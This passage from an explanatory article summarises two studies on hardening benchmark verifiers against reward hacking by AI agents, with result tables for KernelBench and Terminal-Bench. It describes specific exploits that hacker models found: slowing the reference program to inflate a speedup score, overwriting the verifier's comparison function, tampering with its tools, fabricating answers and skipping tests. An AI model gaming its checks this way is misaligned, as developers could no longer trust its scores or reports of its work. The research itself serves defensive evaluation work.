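Zhong and colleagues made two additions to help the hacker and fixer find and repair more flaws. The first, verifier access, lets the hacker read the verifier's code. An agent taking a real test usually can't do this, but access helps a weak hacker find flaws that a stronger one might find without it.

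In KernelBench, for example, agents write fast programs for graphics chips. The verifier calculates speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the agent's program. On one task, a hacker with access to the verifier's code saw that it could raise this ratio by slowing the reference down, and it got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model without the code never found this attack in 49 attempts.

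The second addition is a shared pool of repairs. Tasks in one benchmark often use the same scoring code, so a flaw found in one task usually affects the others. Fixers put general repairs in the pool, and fixers working on other tasks import them. When the researchers ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 first-level tasks, the pool received 171 changes from 45 tasks. The final verifier for task 001 contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from task 001 itself.

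### The results on one KernelBench task

Zhong and colleagues used a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, as both hacker and fixer. They then tested the repaired verifier with held-out attacks by two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Some attackers received no hints, and others received a description of one of 15 publicly reported exploits. They tested only task 001, multiplying two square matrices, because all the first-level tasks use the same verifier.

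The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The full-loop figures are for verifiers that the researchers had relaxed, for a reason explained below.

| Verifier | Gemini, no hint | Gemini, hint | Opus, no hint | Opus, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 62 | 61 | 44 |
| Full loop, round 2 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 11 |
| Full loop, round 5 | 61 | 41 | 2 | 15 |
| Full loop, rounds 8, 11 and 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
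| Verifier access only, labelled robust at round 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared pool only, labelled robust at round 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Neither addition, labelled robust at round 2 | 20 | 52 | 61 | 44 |

From round 8 onward, the full loop's verifier stopped every attack in the collection. Repairs made with a weak model held against two stronger models. The researchers call this weak-to-strong hardening.

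The last row shows that a verifier can be labeled "robust" even when the repairs haven't lowered an attacker's success rate. Without either addition, the hacker stopped finding new exploits after two rounds, so the loop ended and the verifier got the label. Claude Opus 4.7 then succeeded exactly as often as it had against the original verifier. The full loop ran for 14 rounds, including those that only imported repairs from the pool, and its verifier never got the label because the hacker was still finding new exploits at the end.

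More rounds didn't always make the verifier better. Gemini's attacks without hints succeeded 2% of the time in round 2 and 61% of the time in round 5, after the researchers had relaxed that round's verifier. Before the change, the round-5 verifier had stopped all of these attacks but had also rejected every honest solution, so much of its apparent protection came from checks that blocked nearly everything.

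The zeros are good evidence only for a narrow claim. Each model made 49 attempts without hints, so by the 3/n rule its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. At least a few of the 15 known exploits probably couldn't have worked on matrix multiplication, because they depend on features of other problems, such as answers that are always close to zero.

The attackers also couldn't respond to the repairs. Each model wrote its submissions once, without seeing the verifier or its verdict, and the researchers scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. This fairly tests an agent that submits once and learns nothing from the result. But an agent in training receives a score after every attempt, so it can search for whatever the repaired verifier still accepts.

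### Repairs that reject honest work

The loop includes a solver to check that legitimate solutions still pass, because a verifier that rejects everything is impossible to hack. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by replacing the solver with the benchmark's reference solution. That solution never uses the standard method of submitting a custom graphics program, so when the fixer blocked this method along with the exploits, validation still passed and nobody noticed.

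As a result, the raw verifiers from rounds 5, 8 and 13 accepted none of the honest solutions by either model. In round 11 the fixer happened to test a typical honest solution and narrowed the check that rejected it. Acceptance rose to 94% for Gemini's solutions and 22% for Opus's, but later imports from the shared pool overwrote the correction.

After the loop had finished, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that the verifier had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed two checks, which raised acceptance to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus. The relaxed verifiers from round 8 on still stopped every held-out attack. The paper's summary that the loop preserved the solver's pass rate is true only of the relaxed verifiers.

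On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the loop did include a language-model solver, and the damage was smaller, but the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. One task asked the agent to debug a statistical model. To stop hackers from faking a successful fit, the fixer added a check that compared the agent's calculation with a reference, but the check also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula. A single pass by the solver shows only that the tests still accept one honest solution.

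The benefit on these tasks was also smaller than on KernelBench. Gemini's success rate fell from 39% to 17% without hints, and from 50% to 39% with a description of a known exploit. The most effective of the eight known exploits still worked in 73% of attempts.

Whether this was a good trade depends on how strongly a pass now indicates honest work. By the odds formula for survival, a pass multiplies the odds that the agent worked honestly, rather than attacking the verifier, by the share of honest attempts that pass divided by the share of attacks that pass. For attacks without hints, this factor rose from 76/39, or about 1.9, to 65/17, or about 3.8, so a pass became about twice as informative even though the verifier rejected more honest work. For attacks with a hint, it rose only from 1.5 to 1.7. The attackers behind these figures were told to cheat, and an agent that tries to cheat of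 its own accord may be better or worse at it.

Repairs can also create new vulnerabilities. When the hacker had access to the shared pool but not the verifier's code, the success rate of known exploits on Terminal-Bench rose from 43% to 51%, excluding runs a judge considered honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the repairs failed to block these exploits because the hacker had never tried anything like them, and that the repairs added mechanisms the exploits could use.

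Wrong rejections also occur without automated repairs. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In one, the instructions specified a query for one database system, but the tests required a query for another. Eight tasks gave agents too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that scores rose by up to 12 percentage points after the fixes, though the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed. A developer should therefore measure how much honest work a verifier rejects both before and after hardening it.

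### Isolating the verifier and checking each repair

Zeng and colleagues changed two parts of the procedure in October. The first change, which comes before the loop, puts the verifier in a fresh environment and copies over only the files on an approved list. Many attacks work because the verifier runs in the same environment as the agent, where the agent can alter the verifier's tools. To write the first version of the list, the harness runs the reference solution and records which files it changes.

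Isolation alone isn't enough, because the agent still writes the files that the harness copies. If the list of files to copy is too broad, the harness can copy a tampered tool along with the real work. The fixer may therefore edit this list as well as the verifier and the agent's working environment.

The second change replaced the single solver check with three gates, all of which a repair must pass:

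1. **Patch review.** A model compares the old and new versions and rejects a repair that drops an important check or changes what counts as completing the task.
2. **Replay.** The harness runs a collection of known honest solutions, and every one must pass.
3. **Fresh solve.** A solver that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution attempts the task.

If a repair fails, the fixer learns why and tries again. On one task, a repair passed all 11 replays, but a new honest solution turned out to need a file that the repair had left off the approved list. The fixer added the file and kept its other checks.

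The stopping rule is also slightly stricter. Three failed attacks end the loop only if at least one repair to the harness has been accepted and no earlier attack has received full marks against the current version.

Zeng and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as both hacker and fixer. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times under each condition, and the table shows the results as percentages of attempts.

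| Version | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks, no hints | Attacks, known exploits described | Attacks, verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| After isolation | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| One-off repair with gates | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
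| One-off repair without gates | 83.0 | 18.6 | 8.8 | 72.5 |

Isolation provided most of the protection against known exploits, many of which relied on replacing the verifier's tools. It barely hindered an attacker who could read the verifier's code. Later repairs lowered that attacker's success rate, but only to 63.1%.

By the same calculation as before, when attackers had no hints, passing the original verifier multiplied the odds that the work was honest by 1.3, and passing the final verifier multiplied them by 7.5. When attackers could read the verifier, passing the final version multiplied the odds by only 1.4. So if two agents have the same score but only one could have read the verifier, that agent's score deserves less trust.

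The loop accepted only slightly less honest work than the original. The gates seem to be a large part of the reason, because the same loop without any gates accepted only 71.2% of honest attempts. The loop without gates also let through fewer attacks by those who had read the verifier (57.5%), which is another case of a verifier looking stronger because it rejects more of everything. Replay seems to have protected honest work more than the fresh solve did, since acceptance fell to 87.6% without replay and was 91.5% without the fresh solve.

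### Repeated repair compared with one large repair

For the one-off repair, Zeng and colleagues attacked the isolated verifier up to 45 times per task and collected up to 15 successful attacks. The fixer then used them all in a single repair. It had plenty of examples, but every attack targeted the old verifier, so none could reveal a flaw in the repair.

One task involved a fault in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. After the first repairs, the hacker disabled a function that the verifier used to compare answers. The fixer wrote a new one, and the hacker found a way to overwrite it. Later attacks fabricated answers or skipped the tests, and each led to another repair. The one-off repair, by contrast, had kept the vulnerable function. When Claude Opus 5 attacked with the code visible, it succeeded three times out of three against the one-off repair and never against the repeatedly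 repaired verifier.

The paper's discussion compares the loop's 63.1% with 72.5% for the one-off repair without gates. The one-off repair with gates, at 83.3%, is a fairer comparison because the loop also had gates. But part of the loop's advantage may come from spending more, since it cost about $1.45 per task, six times as much as the one-off repair. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't fully separate the effect of repeated rounds from that of extra computing.

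### What three failed attacks show

Zeng and colleagues also hardened 155 SETA tasks and 53 KernelBench tasks. Before hardening, Claude Opus 5 had exploited 295 tasks across all three collections without hints. After hardening, 201 of those tasks (68%) had no successful attack in three attempts.

Three attempts per task is a light test. If an attack still worked 30% of the time, the chance of three failures in a row would be

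0.7³ = 34%.

The upper 95% bound on the success rate after three independent failures is 63%, so the result for any single task is weak evidence. The selection of tasks could also have made the improvement look larger than it was. All 295 tasks had at least one successful attack in the first test, and some would have had none in a second test even without a repair. The effect was probably small, because 70% to 93% of attacks succeeded before hardening, depending on the collection.

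The results across all tasks give more reason for confidence. On Terminal-Bench, 12.1% of attempts succeeded after hardening. If every task had been equally vulnerable, about 32% would have had at least one success in three attempts, but only 17.6% did. The successes were concentrated in a minority of tasks, so many of the others probably have success rates well below 12%.

Still, a flaw can remain even when the success rate is low. Without hints, Claude Opus 5 failed to exploit about 84 of the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. When it could read the verifier, it exploited about 73 of the 102, which must include at least 55 of those 84. Roughly two-thirds of the tasks that looked clean therefore had a flaw that the model could find with more information.

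The 68% average also combines very different results. After hardening, attacks without hints still succeeded on about half of the SETA tasks but on none of the KernelBench tasks. The 102 Terminal-Bench tasks were all ones that GPT-5.6 Luna could both solve and hack, so we can't infer from them how common these flaws are in other benchmarks.

### What hardening can and cannot establish

Evidence that a hardened verifier works has to come from attacks that weren't used to repair it. The fixer has already seen the attacks used in the loop, so their failure shows little more than that the fixer followed instructions. Known exploits from other people are a better test, and a stronger model that can adapt its attacks is better still.

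The right test also depends on what future agents will be able to see. If the verifier's code stays secret, attacks made without it are a reasonable guide. But many benchmarks publish their code, and an agent with internet access might find it, so for those benchmarks it is safer to plan for the success rate with the code visible. On KernelBench in October, Claude Opus 5 never succeeded against the hardened verifiers without the code, but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with it.

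On one KernelBench task, a stronger attacker found a flaw after the loop had stopped. The loop accepted five repairs, three further attacks failed, and the harness labelled the verifier robust. Claude Opus 5 then found that it could do the work on a different chip from the one the verifier was timing.

Zhong and colleagues argue that this matters less if the hacker and the agent under test are equally capable. They would tend to think of the same attacks, so the agent would be unlikely to find one the hacker had missed. But the hacker makes at most a few dozen attempts per task, while an agent in training may make many more and is rewarded whenever one works. Developers would therefore have to keep attacking and repairing the verifier as the agent improves. Neither paper tested this during training.

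Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to erase a file securely by overwriting it several times. Inside the isolated environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no check of the final state can show whether the agent followed the instruction. A SETA-style check of a network report has a milder version of this problem if the agent must monitor traffic but the verifier checks only the finished report. The designer could record how the agent did the work, give the verifier access to the underlying disk, or drop the requirement.

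Sometimes the best repair is to remove the task. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because their solutions had become public. Once a solution is public, checking the submission alone can show that it is correct, but not whether the agent worked it out or copied it.
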